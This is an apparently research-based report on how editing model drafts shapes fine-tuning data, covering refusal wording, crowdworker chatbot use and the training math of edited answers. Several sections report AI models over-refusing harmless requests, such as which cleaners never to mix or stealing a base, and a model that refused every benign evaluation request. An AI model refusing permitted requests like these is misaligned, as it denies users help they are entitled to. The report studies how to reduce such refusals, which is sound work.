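Chooi (2026) compares Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because a major annotation company stopped operating in Nigeria between their releases. The study measures how close each model's word pairs are to Nigerian and American English. This avoids the artificial setting of a rating experiment, but Meta also changed much else between the two models.

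Chatbots and African writers may sound alike because both learned from formal English. Olang, a Kenyan writer, recognizes ChatGPT's balanced sentences and transitional phrases as the product of formal schooling in English, and models also learn from large amounts of formal prose. The resemblance could therefore arise without contractors.

The evidence that regional English explains "delve" is therefore weak. It also concerns ratings, which affect a model differently from edits. A rater can reward a word they would never type, but a word appears in edited data only if the editor types it or leaves it in. Regional usage may have most of its effect through the words editors leave in, since someone who finds a word ordinary has no reason to remove it.

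### Scratch answers that aren't

All these comparisons assume that contractors write the from-scratch answers themselves. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked crowdworkers to summarize research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), estimated the share at about 30 percent. Asking people not to use a model and making it harder, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut that share roughly in half. The follow-up also found that using a model produced good but more uniform summaries.

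The rate of undisclosed chatbot use may be lower among contractors whom a developer has screened and pays by the hour than among people paid a small fee to summarize text, which invites shortcuts. Rates may also have risen as chatbots have become better and more familiar. Undisclosed use makes demonstrations supposedly written from scratch more like edited ones, so studies comparing the two will tend to underestimate the difference.

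Undisclosed chatbot use is worse for a developer than open editing because the contractor picks the drafting model, perhaps one whose terms forbid training on its output, and nobody stores the draft. Binoculars' 61 percent on Beemo suggests that a detector will often miss a chatbot's answer once a competent person has reworked it. Keystroke records are more informative because they show when a 200-word answer was pasted in all at once, but a contractor can still retype an answer from another screen.

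### The case for a consistent style

Uniform data has advantages. Users expect an assistant to sound consistent from one question to the next, and a model may learn a task more easily if the examples don't switch between 40 people's ideas of a good answer.

*SCAR* (2024) divides style into linguistic form, such as bullet points and transitional phrases, and "instructional surprisal", which is how unexpected an answer's content is given the prompt. When asked about sorting algorithms, for example, GPT-3.5 reliably suggests standard ones such as merge sort, while people sometimes suggest unusual ones such as Stooge sort. Among datasets of similar quality, those with a more consistent style produced better models. In some cases, a model trained on less than 1 percent of a dataset, chosen for consistency, matched one trained on all of it.

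Edited drafts have an advantage in stylistic consistency because they get much of it from the drafting model without extra work. Light editing could make a draft less consistent, though, if an editor adds a chatty sentence to a formal answer. A strict style guide can also make answers written from scratch more consistent, but contractors need training to follow it.

Few users will miss variety in how an assistant formats a list, but they may well miss an unusual suggestion that only one contractor in 20 would have made. A developer could therefore have people write answers from scratch and then have an editor standardize only the formatting. That would cost more than editing a model's drafts, but people would still decide what each answer contains.

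## How editing shapes the wording of refusals

A uniform style is mostly an advantage in ordinary answers, but in refusals it can affect which requests a model answers. Models often begin refusals with the same few words, and editors have little reason to change an opening like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which is polite and grammatical. A model fine-tuned on hundreds of refusals with that opening may start using it whenever a request contains an alarming word, even if the request is harmless.

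### The parts of a refusal

A refusal can have four parts: a stock opening phrase, a reason, a judgment of the user and an offer of other help. In this invented example, a tenant writes: "My landlord won't return my deposit. Write an email from his bank that gets him to enter his password." The table shows a model's draft, an editor's version and what the editor might have written from scratch.

| Part | Draft | Edited draft | Written from scratch |
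|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | I won't write that one. |
| Reason | This request is unethical. | An email posing as his bank could let someone empty his account. | It's phishing, and you could be prosecuted for it. |
| Judgment | You should think about how your actions affect others. | (deleted) | (none) |
| Offer | Let me know if you have any other questions. | I can help you write a letter asking for the deposit. | A letter that sets a deadline and mentions small claims court might work. Shall I draft it? |

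The edited version keeps only the draft's opening and is much better. It explains the problem, drops the scolding and offers something useful.

Judgment of the user can be harder to spot when it is in a refusal's offer of other help. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an OpenAI model declines to explain how to make a bomb, then offers help with "something that doesn't threaten people's safety and lives". The researchers class this refusal as judgmental, but an editor looking for open criticism of the user might leave the offer in.

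Offers of help can also reflect the assumptions of the people who choose them. When OpenAI's annotators ranked responses to messages about self-harm, some favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere. An editor who adds a phone number to a draft could make the same mistake.

Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) found in *Cannot or Should Not?* that many refusals give no reason. They collected 8,650 refusals from public training data and sorted them into 16 categories. Some categories cover things a model shouldn't do, such as reveal private information, and others cover things it can't do, such as report news from after its training. Four people independently labeled 501 of the refusals, and all four chose the same single category for only 27 percent of them. The researchers deliberately chose varied and unusual examples, so agreement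 on typical refusals is probably higher.

An editor who adds a missing reason to a refusal has to guess why the model refused. If a draft reads "I can't give you her phone number", the model may not have the number, or it may be withholding it to protect her privacy. A wrong guess could train the model to make false statements about its own abilities.

The collection contains little evidence about how people write refusals from scratch. More than 7,000 of the refusals come from chatbot conversations or datasets of model-generated answers. Only 27 come from Dolly, a dataset that employees of the software company Databricks wrote by hand. These counts don't show how common refusals are in each source, because the researchers searched for text similar to refusals they had already found.

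### A thousand edited refusals

If 900 of 1,000 drafts open with "I'm sorry, but I can't" and editors replace that opening in 90 of them, the finished dataset has 810 refusals with the same opening. People writing 1,000 refusals from scratch might use it 200 times and otherwise start with "No", "I won't" or the reason for refusing.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the two datasets could differ. In both, the reasons and offers vary with the request, so a model can learn to make them relevant. But the opening hardly varies in the edited set, so a model can predict it from any sign that the request is sensitive. A model that matched the edited data exactly would use the formula in 81 percent of its refusals, and possibly in all of them if it always chose the most probable word. A model trained on the scratch data and always choosing the most probable word could also use the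 formula in every refusal, if no other opening were as common.

Where a stock refusal phrase appears may matter as much as how often it appears. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", it is very likely to continue with a refusal, even though it hasn't yet written anything about the request.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of models trained on edited refusals with models trained on refusals written from scratch. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes the closest experiment. The researchers fine-tuned small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, varying only the form of the refusals. A language model generated the versions, so the experiment doesn't show what human editors would do.

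The table gives results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on two tests. The first has harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and the second has 100 harmful instructions.

| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock opening, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 4% |
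| Stock opening only | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied openings, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason, then refusal at the end | 60% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Removing the stock opening raised the share of harmless requests answered from 39 to 71 percent. Varying the opening produced half of that gain, so editors may help somewhat by rephrasing the apology. The score was low with "Thank you for asking!", which doesn't refuse anything, and this suggests that repetition is part of the problem.

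The model answered fewer harmless requests when it trained on refusals with a reason after the stock opening than when it trained on the opening alone. Mistral 7B, a model from another company, showed the same pattern. This suggests that the edit in the deposit example, which improved the reason and kept the opening, may not help either. But that edit gave a reason specific to the request, and Kim and Kim tested specific reasons only without the opening.

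Dropping the opening may make models less safe. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 2 to 6 percent for Llama and from 0 to 6 percent for Mistral. The two versions were about equally safe when tested on requests disguised to get around safety training. A developer might accept the increase for everyday topics but not for weapons.

In another test, Kim and Kim added the stock opening only to refusals of requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions containing it that the model answered fell from 88 to 72 percent. The effect also spread beyond the chosen word. The model answered 60 percent of harmless questions about money before the change, but only 42 percent when they attached the opening to any of the other four words tested.

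Refusals made up a fifth of the training examples in these experiments, and the main models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The effect could be weaker in a larger model trained on a smaller share of refusals.

### Changing rules for a good refusal

In 2023, Meta told the people writing demonstrations for Llama 2 to put harmlessness before helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. They were to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, then add further information if possible. Meta stopped relying on safety demonstrations after a few thousand, partly because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

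Meta also had Llama 2 generate safer answers by adding an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", then trained the model on those answers without the instruction. The instruction could make a good answer worse by filling it with generic concerns, so Meta kept the new answer only if a safety reward model scored it higher than the original. An editor correcting drafts made this way would probably need to replace many vague reasons for refusing.

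In 2024, Meta found that Llama 3's training data overused apologetic phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", and it balanced the share of examples containing them. An editor working on one answer at a time could hardly have made this correction.

Meta also wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals and revised its existing safety data to follow it, using both model rewrites and human edits. This is the clearest documented case of a developer editing refusals for tone. Meta says the wording improved significantly, but it gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of the human edits from that of the model's rewrites.

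Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wrote much more detailed rules. They broke responses down into 21 true-or-false statements, such as that the response contains an apology or that it criticizes the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and these probabilities became part of the reward in reinforcement learning. For a request such as criminal advice, the ideal refusal contained only a short apology and a statement of inability. For messages about self-harm, the ideal response contained an apology that acknowledged the person's feelings and gentle encouragement to seek help. Under the rule for criminal advice, the reason and the offer that the editor improved in the deposit example would both have been faults.

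A year later, OpenAI wanted refusals to include both. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training used for GPT-5. If the model can't safely help even in part, it should decline courteously, give a brief reason and suggest alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a response is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a one-line refusal is perfectly safe but scores 0.2 for helpfulness. It earns 0.2, while an equally safe refusal with a useful alternative might earn 0.7. A clearly unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is.

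The supervised examples for this method came from a model too. OpenAI gave that model the safety policy along with each prompt, and a second model filtered out unsafe answers. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the new method made a model safer on requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on malicious ones. But the method changed both how the model refused and which requests it answered, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

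When a user asked for the electrical settings to ignite a firework compound from a distance, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave the details if the question sounded technical, but refused in a single line if it was phrased more bluntly. GPT-5 still begins with "Sorry" and "I can't help", but then identifies the details it is withholding and suggests official standards and certified equipment.

A refusal that a judge rates highly may still be a poor training example. The scoring criteria in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) are a clear refusal, a brief reason and politeness, with a safe alternative optional. A judge using these criteria might give a low score to a refusal that consists only of a reason, although Kim and Kim's models answered more harmless requests after training on such refusals.

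Developers seem able to reduce scolding. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' published rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and found that OpenAI's models did comparatively well at avoiding judgmental refusals. Editors can also easily find and delete scolding, which is harder to do with an opening that is a problem only because it appears in hundreds of other answers.

### When the right edit is an answer

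All these rules for wording assume that the model was right to refuse. Suppose someone asks, "Which household cleaners should I never mix?" and the model drafts this invented refusal:

> I'm sorry, but I can't help with mixing chemicals. It's dangerous and irresponsible.

An editor asked to improve the tone might write:

> I'm sorry, but I can't help with mixing cleaning products, because some combinations release toxic gas. I can suggest ways to clean safely with one product at a time.

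The edited refusal is polite, gives a specific reason and offers an alternative. But the user was trying to avoid the danger, so the right answer is a short list of products not to mix, starting with bleach and ammonia.

Editors who anchor on a draft's refusal could easily miss that it should have been an answer. Discarding the draft and writing an answer also takes longer than fixing the tone. If the instructions put harmlessness first, as Llama 2's did, leaving the refusal in place may also seem safer. This is an inference from research on other kinds of drafts. None of these studies measured how often editors reword a refusal that should have been an answer.

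If editors often polish a mistaken refusal instead of replacing it with an answer, the trained model will probably refuse harmless requests more often. Imagine a dataset with 300 harmless prompts that sound risky, where the drafting model refuses 60 of them. If editors turn half of those refusals into answers, 30 remain, so one in ten of the harmless prompts still trains the model to refuse. Improving the wording of those 30 doesn't reduce their number, and it may make the mistakes harder for a reviewer to spot. Editors can also make the opposite error by polishing a dangerous answer that should have been a refusal.

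OpenAI found that unbalanced safety data can make a model over-refuse badly. For each prompt, annotators rated four responses and supplied an ideal one, either by copying an existing response or by writing their own. In the first attempt, the trained model refused every request in the evaluation that it should have answered. Mu and colleagues traced this to the reward model's data, where only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the badly rated responses, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. Safety examples made up only about 1 percent of that data.

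The researchers fixed the imbalance by taking refusals from a list of about 50 and adding them as examples of bad responses to harmless prompts. In a human evaluation, the retrained model still refused about 15 percent of harmless requests, compared with 3 percent for the model trained with rule-based rewards. When asked about stealing a base in baseball, the retrained model replied, "I am sorry, but I can't assist with that request." It gave no unsafe responses in that evaluation, compared with about 3 percent for the other model.

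Yet models learned the wording of refusals well from human data. Medium-sized models trained on it used the ideal style in 94 percent of cases where a flat refusal was right, compared with 77 percent for those trained with rule-based rewards. A model can therefore learn to phrase refusals as its developer wants and still refuse the wrong requests.

When a model wrongly refuses a request, editing its output has an advantage over writing a demonstration from scratch, as long as the editor recognizes the mistake. Replacing the refusal with an answer creates a preference pair in which the refusal is the worse response, which is the kind of example OpenAI's data lacked. If the editor only polishes the refusal, the pair trains the model to refuse more politely, and neither response contains the correct answer.

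A single score for refusals can hide this problem. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level severity scale, on which level 5 includes refusals that scold the user and level 2 includes refusals that offer a useful, safe alternative. The editor of the cleaning-products draft could move it from level 5 to level 2 without answering the question. Developers should therefore record whether refusing was right separately from how good the wording is. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly describes a method for steering a model's responses that is meant to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

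One way to collect such edits is to have someone classify the prompt before seeing a draft. The categories could be the three that OpenAI used for GPT-5: answer in full, give only safe general guidance, or decline and suggest alternatives. An editor would then correct the draft if it was the right kind of response, and otherwise write one from scratch. Meta had a similar rule for reviewing Llama 2's demonstrations. Reviewers could fix grammar, structure and style, but had to reject an answer that needed major changes.

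People won't always agree on a prompt's category. When OpenAI's automatic labels marked a training prompt as one the model should answer, the human labels matched 85 percent of the time. Prompts near the boundary between categories therefore need a second opinion before anyone improves the wording of the response.

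## What the training objective does with an edited answer

When a developer fine-tunes a model on edited answers, the loss trains the model to predict every word, whether the editor typed it or kept it from the draft. Some words change the model more than others.

### What each token does to the model

At each position in an answer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, its probability is

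$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

When the demonstration's next token is $y$, the loss at that position is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

To see how training changes the score of any token $v$, differentiate the loss with respect to $z_v$. The first term gives −1 if $v$ is the target and 0 otherwise. The second term gives $p_v$. Together they are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

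where $\mathbb{1}[v = y]$ equals 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. Training moves the scores against this gradient. It pushes the target's score up by an amount proportional to $1 - p_y$, and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. A target with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, and a target with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95.

In a hypothetical edited answer of 200 tokens, the editor kept 188 from the draft and typed 12 new ones. The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each kept token and 0.05 to each new one.

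| | Kept tokens | Changed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 188 | 12 |
| Loss per token | 0.105 | 3.00 |
| Total loss | 19.8 | 35.9 |
| Push per token | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Total push on the targets | 18.8 | 11.4 |

The changed tokens make up 6 percent of the text and 64 percent of the loss, but the kept tokens contribute more to the total push, 18.8 compared with 11.4. Which tokens matter more in practice depends on whether the many small pushes from the kept tokens point the same way across the dataset or cancel out.

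A deletion adds no token to the edited answer, but it still affects the loss. The leap-year draft began with "Great question!" and the edited version begins with "The". If the model gives "Great" a probability of 0.8 as the first word and "The" a probability of 0.1, training pushes "The" up by 0.9 and "Great" down by 0.8. Training on "The", which the editor didn't type, therefore teaches the model to drop the compliment.

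An answer written from scratch would contain more tokens to which the model gives a low probability. If 60 of its 200 tokens had a probability of 0.2 and the rest 0.9, the total loss would be about 111, twice that of the edited answer. Training on it would therefore change the model more, but some of that change would only teach the writer's phrasing, because a token's loss depends only on its probability, whether the token is part of a better idea or just an unusual choice of word.

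### Words the editor left alone

Suppose the model gives "usually" a probability of 0.6 at some point in an answer and "often" a probability of 0.4. At temperature 1, the model picks each token in proportion to its probability, so 60 percent of its drafts contain "usually". Training on one of those drafts pushes the score of "usually" up by 0.4. Training on one of the others pushes it down by 0.6. The average push is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$, and the same holds for any token:

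$$\sum_y p_y \left(p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y]\right) = p_v - p_v = 0$$

A model trained on its own unedited samples therefore does not change on average, although any finite set of samples will shift it slightly at random.

Editors upset this balance by choosing what to keep. If 60 of 100 drafts contain "usually" and 40 contain "often", and an editor who dislikes "often" replaces it with another word in 20 drafts, the words left in place push "usually" up by a total of $60 \times 0.4 - 20 \times 0.6 = 12$. A kept word can therefore carry information if the editor would have changed the alternative. If the editor has no preference, the model learns nothing on average from the kept words.

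Greedy drafting, in which the model always picks the most probable token, also upsets the balance. The model writes "usually" in all 100 drafts, and the editor keeps it each time because it's fine. Training on these drafts pushes the probability of "usually" towards 1, so the model hardly ever uses "often", which would have been fine too. Greedy drafts can therefore strengthen a model's existing habits even if editors correct every error. Wang and colleagues drafted the HelpSteer3 answers greedily, so fine-tuning one of the drafting models on them could have this effect.

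*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested the zero-average argument on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, without any editors. In each of five rounds, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers. In the standard version, the entropy of its answers, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens, fell by 60 percent in four rounds. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only from 57.3 to 56.7 percent, but on the 20 percent of test questions where the model was most confident, it fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent.

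The standard version broke the argument's conditions in two ways. It trained on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that particular sample. It also cut off the least likely tokens when sampling, so the model always took its top choice when that choice had a probability of at least 95 percent. This applied to 73 percent of sampling steps at the start and 90 percent by the end. Sumit and colleagues found that the second pass caused most of the entropy loss and the cutoff caused the rest. With one pass over samples drawn without the cutoff, entropy stayed flat, though they ran that version only once. They didn't test fully greedy drafts, which by the same reasoning should narrow the model's choices at least as much.

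Developers may sometimes want training on a model's own text to change the model. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on its own solutions to programming problems without checking whether any of them work. Developers choose the temperature and the cutoff, and one solution per problem is enough. For edited demonstrations, exact samples at temperature 1 avoid a built-in push towards the model's existing habits, but they contain more odd word choices than greedy drafts, so editors have more to fix.

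The argument also assumes that the model being trained wrote the drafts. If another model wrote them, training on the words the editor kept shifts the trained model towards the other model's style, even if the drafts were sampled at temperature 1.

### The uncorrected draft becomes more likely too

An edited answer shares most of its words with the draft, so training on it can also make the draft more likely, including its mistakes. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) measured this in translation by fine-tuning Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, on 7,000 post-edited translations of Wikipedia text into German and 9,290 of Microsoft Office text into Russian. Other systems had written the drafts. Editors had left 57 percent of the Russian examples and 6 percent of the German ones unchanged.

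Ordinary fine-tuning on the post-edits also made the original machine translations more probable, although the model had never trained on them. In Russian, the originals gained more probability than the post-edits, so fine-tuning weakened the model's preference for the post-edits.

Berger and colleagues then tried training on both versions of each translation. Direct preference optimization always rewards a wider margin between the two texts. They chose a related method, identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed margin. With $e$ for the edited text, $d$ for the draft and $p_0$ for the frozen starting model, its loss is

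$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{p_\theta(e \mid x)}{p_0(e \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(d \mid x)}{p_0(d \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

They used IPO alone and IPO combined with the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the post-edit. They also tried each after a first stage of ordinary fine-tuning.

The table shows results on the test sets. The margin is the average log-probability per token of the post-edit minus that of the machine translation, excluding unedited pairs. The score is from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic quality measure with a maximum of 100.

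| Training | German margin | Russian margin | German score | Russian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.049 | 0.161 | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Fine-tuning on post-edits | 0.073 | 0.133 | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 0.134 | 0.217 | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Mixed | 0.124 | 0.240 | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 0.157 | 0.263 | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| Fine-tuning, then mixed | 0.150 | 0.419 | 97.57 | 94.76 |

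A margin of 0.049 means the model gives each token of the post-edit about 5 percent more probability on average. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to about 8 percent in German, and fine-tuning followed by IPO raised it to 17 percent.

The Russian results show why the first stage matters. Before training, the model often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the text it was given. IPO taught it to rank one translation above another but did little to make it produce either. Ordinary fine-tuning fixed that problem, and preference training then improved the result.

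The second stage brought modest gains on the automatic measure, 0.6 points in German and 1.2 in Russian. A smaller version of that measure was also used to decide when to stop each training run, which may have favored methods that suit it, although a different measure gave a broadly similar ranking. After preference training, even the German model with the strongest preference for post-edits gave the uncorrected translation a higher probability than the post-edit in about 30 percent of the test pairs.

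### How much of the gap an edit closes

A model that learned its edited data perfectly would be only as good as the edited answers. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how far those answers can still be from an ideal.

For a given prompt, consider three distributions over possible answers: the model's drafts $p_0$, the edited answers $p_E$ and the ideal answers $p_*$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest chance, over all possible drafts, that the editor ends up with the single best answer. Then

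$$\text{TV}(p_E, p_*) \leq (1 - \gamma)\, \text{TV}(p_0, p_*)$$

If the drafts are 0.40 away from the ideal and $\gamma$ is 0.25, the edited answers are at most $0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.30$ away. Collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't lower that limit, because extra data only helps the model copy the edited answers more exactly. A second round of editing could lower it to 0.225 if the trained model matched the edited answers perfectly and editors corrected its new drafts equally well.

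In their proof, Misra and colleagues first show that editing leaves the ideal distribution unchanged, because if the drafts already followed it, edits from one answer to another would be balanced by edits in the reverse direction. Second, the editor has at least a $\gamma$ chance of reaching the same best answer whatever the draft, so at most a fraction $1 - \gamma$ of the drafts' distance from the ideal distribution remains after editing.

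The first step needs a strong assumption about editors. If the ideal distribution makes answer B nine times as likely as answer A, an editor must be nine times as likely to turn A into B as to turn B into A, and this must hold for every pair of answers. The theory also assumes that $\gamma$ is above zero and that the model can represent the distributions involved. Real editors may not behave so regularly. If nobody notices a certain omission, $\gamma$ is zero for that prompt, and the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. Anchoring would also lower $\gamma$, by making editors less likely to turn a mediocre draft into the best answer.

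The definition of "ideal" also favors the draft. Misra and colleagues define the ideal distribution as the one that best balances needing few edits with staying close to the drafting model. An answer that editors tend to leave alone therefore counts as good, even if they didn't notice what was missing.

The bound doesn't cover demonstrations written from scratch. If a person never reads the draft, its distance from the ideal can't affect their answer, but that answer may itself be more than 0.30 from the ideal, and a tired contractor's might be 0.50 away.

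The bound for preference training has no leftover distance that depends on $\gamma$, because a partial improvement still shows the model which direction is better. But the pairs have to cover the kinds of answers the trained model might give, and training needs more data as that coverage gets worse.

### Thorough and partial editors

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks, writing summaries and emails. The tasks come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), and they require the model to learn a user's unstated preferences from edits alone. For example, the user might want Wikipedia pages summarized in brief, parallel bullet points, or movie reviews summarized in a question-and-answer style.

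Llama 3.1 8B wrote drafts with greedy decoding, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, edited them in place of human editors. A thorough editor enforced every preference on the list, while a partial editor enforced a random selection each time. Each editor produced 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. After training, every model wrote 200 new texts for the thorough editor to edit. The table shows how much editing these texts still needed on average, relative to draft length, so lower is better.

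| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Direct preference optimization | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Fine-tuning on thoroughly edited summaries worked well, but fine-tuning on partially edited ones achieved almost nothing, as the theory predicts. The difference was smaller for emails. The three runs on partially edited summaries varied widely, so 0.93 is a rough figure.

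Preference training handled partial edits better in both tasks, but on thorough summaries the model did worse than with no training. Models trained with a preference loss also tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repeated text before scoring.

Using both losses together was by far the best method for summaries, but on partially edited emails it did no better than leaving the model untrained. Misra and colleagues suspect they chose a poor balance between the two losses. Their safest option was to keep several trained models, try each one on live requests, and shift towards those whose answers needed the least editing. It was rarely the best method in any one setting but had the smallest worst-case shortfall. The main patterns held when Llama 3.3 70B replaced the original editor at test time.

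Unlike people, the simulated editors had a written list of what to look for and didn't get tired. When Gao and colleagues built the original simulation with GPT-4, it changed every draft, even those that already satisfied the preferences, so they added a step to check whether any edit was needed. Human editors more often change too little. The experiment compares training methods on complete and incomplete edits, but it doesn't show which kind a team of contractors would produce.

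Gao and colleagues also proposed a way to use edits without fine-tuning. A language model compares each draft with its edited version, describes the preference behind the change, and adds that description to the prompt for similar requests later. If editors keep deleting opening compliments, the description might be "no pleasantries". The user can read and correct this description, which is much harder with a change to a model's parameters.

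### Preference pairs

Training on the draft as well as the edited answer can keep shared text from dominating. Let $m$ be the quantity inside the logistic function in the direct preference optimization loss, which is $\beta$ times the margin between the two texts. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,(1 - \sigma(m)) \left[\nabla \log p_\theta(e \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(d \mid x)\right]$$

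If both texts open with the same words, those words contribute equally to the two terms in the bracket and cancel. Once the texts diverge, even identical words no longer cancel, because the words before them differ. Training raises the probability of such a word after the preceding words of the edited answer and lowers it after those of the draft.

The amount that cancels therefore depends heavily on where the first edit falls. If an editor corrects a date in the last line, nearly the whole answer cancels. In the leap-year example, the editor deleted the first word, so the two texts have no shared opening and nothing cancels exactly.

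A known weakness of training on preference pairs is that the loss depends only on the margin between the edited answer and the draft, which can widen even as the edited answer becomes less likely. If the log-probability of the edited answer falls by 1 and that of the draft falls by 3, the margin grows by 2 and the loss decreases. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) discusses this problem and argues that the rejected answer has a disproportionate influence on training. In Berger and colleagues' German experiment, IPO alone also made both versions less likely. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss counteracts this by directly raising the probability of the edited answer.

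### Weights on individual tokens

A developer can also compare the draft with the edited answer word by word and give the changed words more weight. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) does this with medical notes that doctors and scribes had corrected in their normal work. In one example, the draft "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". An alignment program matches "patient" and "aspirin" and marks the rest as changed.

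Their method trains on both the original and edited texts, with separate weights for kept and changed words. It raises the probability of words the editor kept or added. For words the editor removed, it uses the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1 - p)$, which increases with $p$, the probability the model assigns to the word. The derivative of this loss with respect to the word's score is $p$, so training lowers the score most strongly for removed words that still have a high probability.

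The method can penalize a word that isn't a mistake. After the incorrect words "the patient takes one aspirin", "daily" is a sensible continuation. The mistake was in "takes", but the method also penalizes "daily" because the editor removed it.

Yao and colleagues trained a T5 summarization model on 1,279 edited passages and measured how many words its new summaries shared with the doctors' versions. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 57.77 out of 100. Putting more weight on the added words gave 57.84, which is no real improvement. Adding the penalty on removed words gave 58.39. With the penalty, the model repeated about 5 percent fewer of the words editors had removed. It also used 7 percent fewer of the words they had added but 7 percent more of the added medical concepts, so it may have learned some of the content without the exact wording.

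They also compared their method with direct preference optimization on GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, and theirs scored higher. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the edited version's probability more than the draft's in only 37 percent of test pairs. Unedited pairs can't count toward that share, so it may be higher among passages with real edits. Still, the result fits Berger and colleagues' finding that training raises the draft's probability too.

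People don't necessarily have to supply corrections for token weights to work. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, had ten people, most of them translation students, correct some machine translations of TED talks and only mark the wrong words in others. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long. For the marked sentences, the researchers gave each correct word a weight of 0.5 and each wrong word a weight of −0.5:

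$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(d_t \mid x, d_{<t})$$

Corrections and markings improved the translation model equally, raising its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 23.9 to 24.6. When the researchers used only a fifth of the corrections, to match the effort of marking, the model scored 24.1.

It isn't clear that identifying the wrong words caused the improvement. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the individual word weights with a single weight for each sentence, the scores were 24.6 for corrections and 24.5 for markings. Participants also had no way to mark omissions, and they asked for one. Marking is therefore a poor fit for chat answers, where omissions are among the hardest faults to catch.

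*HyperEdit* (2025) uses token weights to train a model that edits text on request. Such a model can reduce its loss by copying the original, as NVIDIA's editing model did. *HyperEdit* adds a second loss, averaged only over the tokens that the edit inserted or replaced. If the ordinary loss is also an average and the two losses have equal weight, each changed token in the invented 200-token answer counts almost 18 times as much as a kept one.

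This kind of weighting ignores deletions. If the editor cuts "Great question!" and the answer now starts with "The", training on "The" as the first word teaches the model to skip the stock opening. But "The" was already in the draft, so it counts as unchanged and gets no extra weight. A developer who wants to get rid of stock openings could therefore give extra weight to other edits but not to the words that teach the model to skip them. Yao and colleagues' penalty on removed words avoids this problem.

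### Small corrections to wrong answers

*Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) combined small edits with a loss suited to them. Lin and Han collected Qwen3-8B's wrong solutions to math problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct the faulty steps and leave the rest unchanged. They discarded corrections in which more than 60 percent of the text was new, and trained on about 4,000 pairs.

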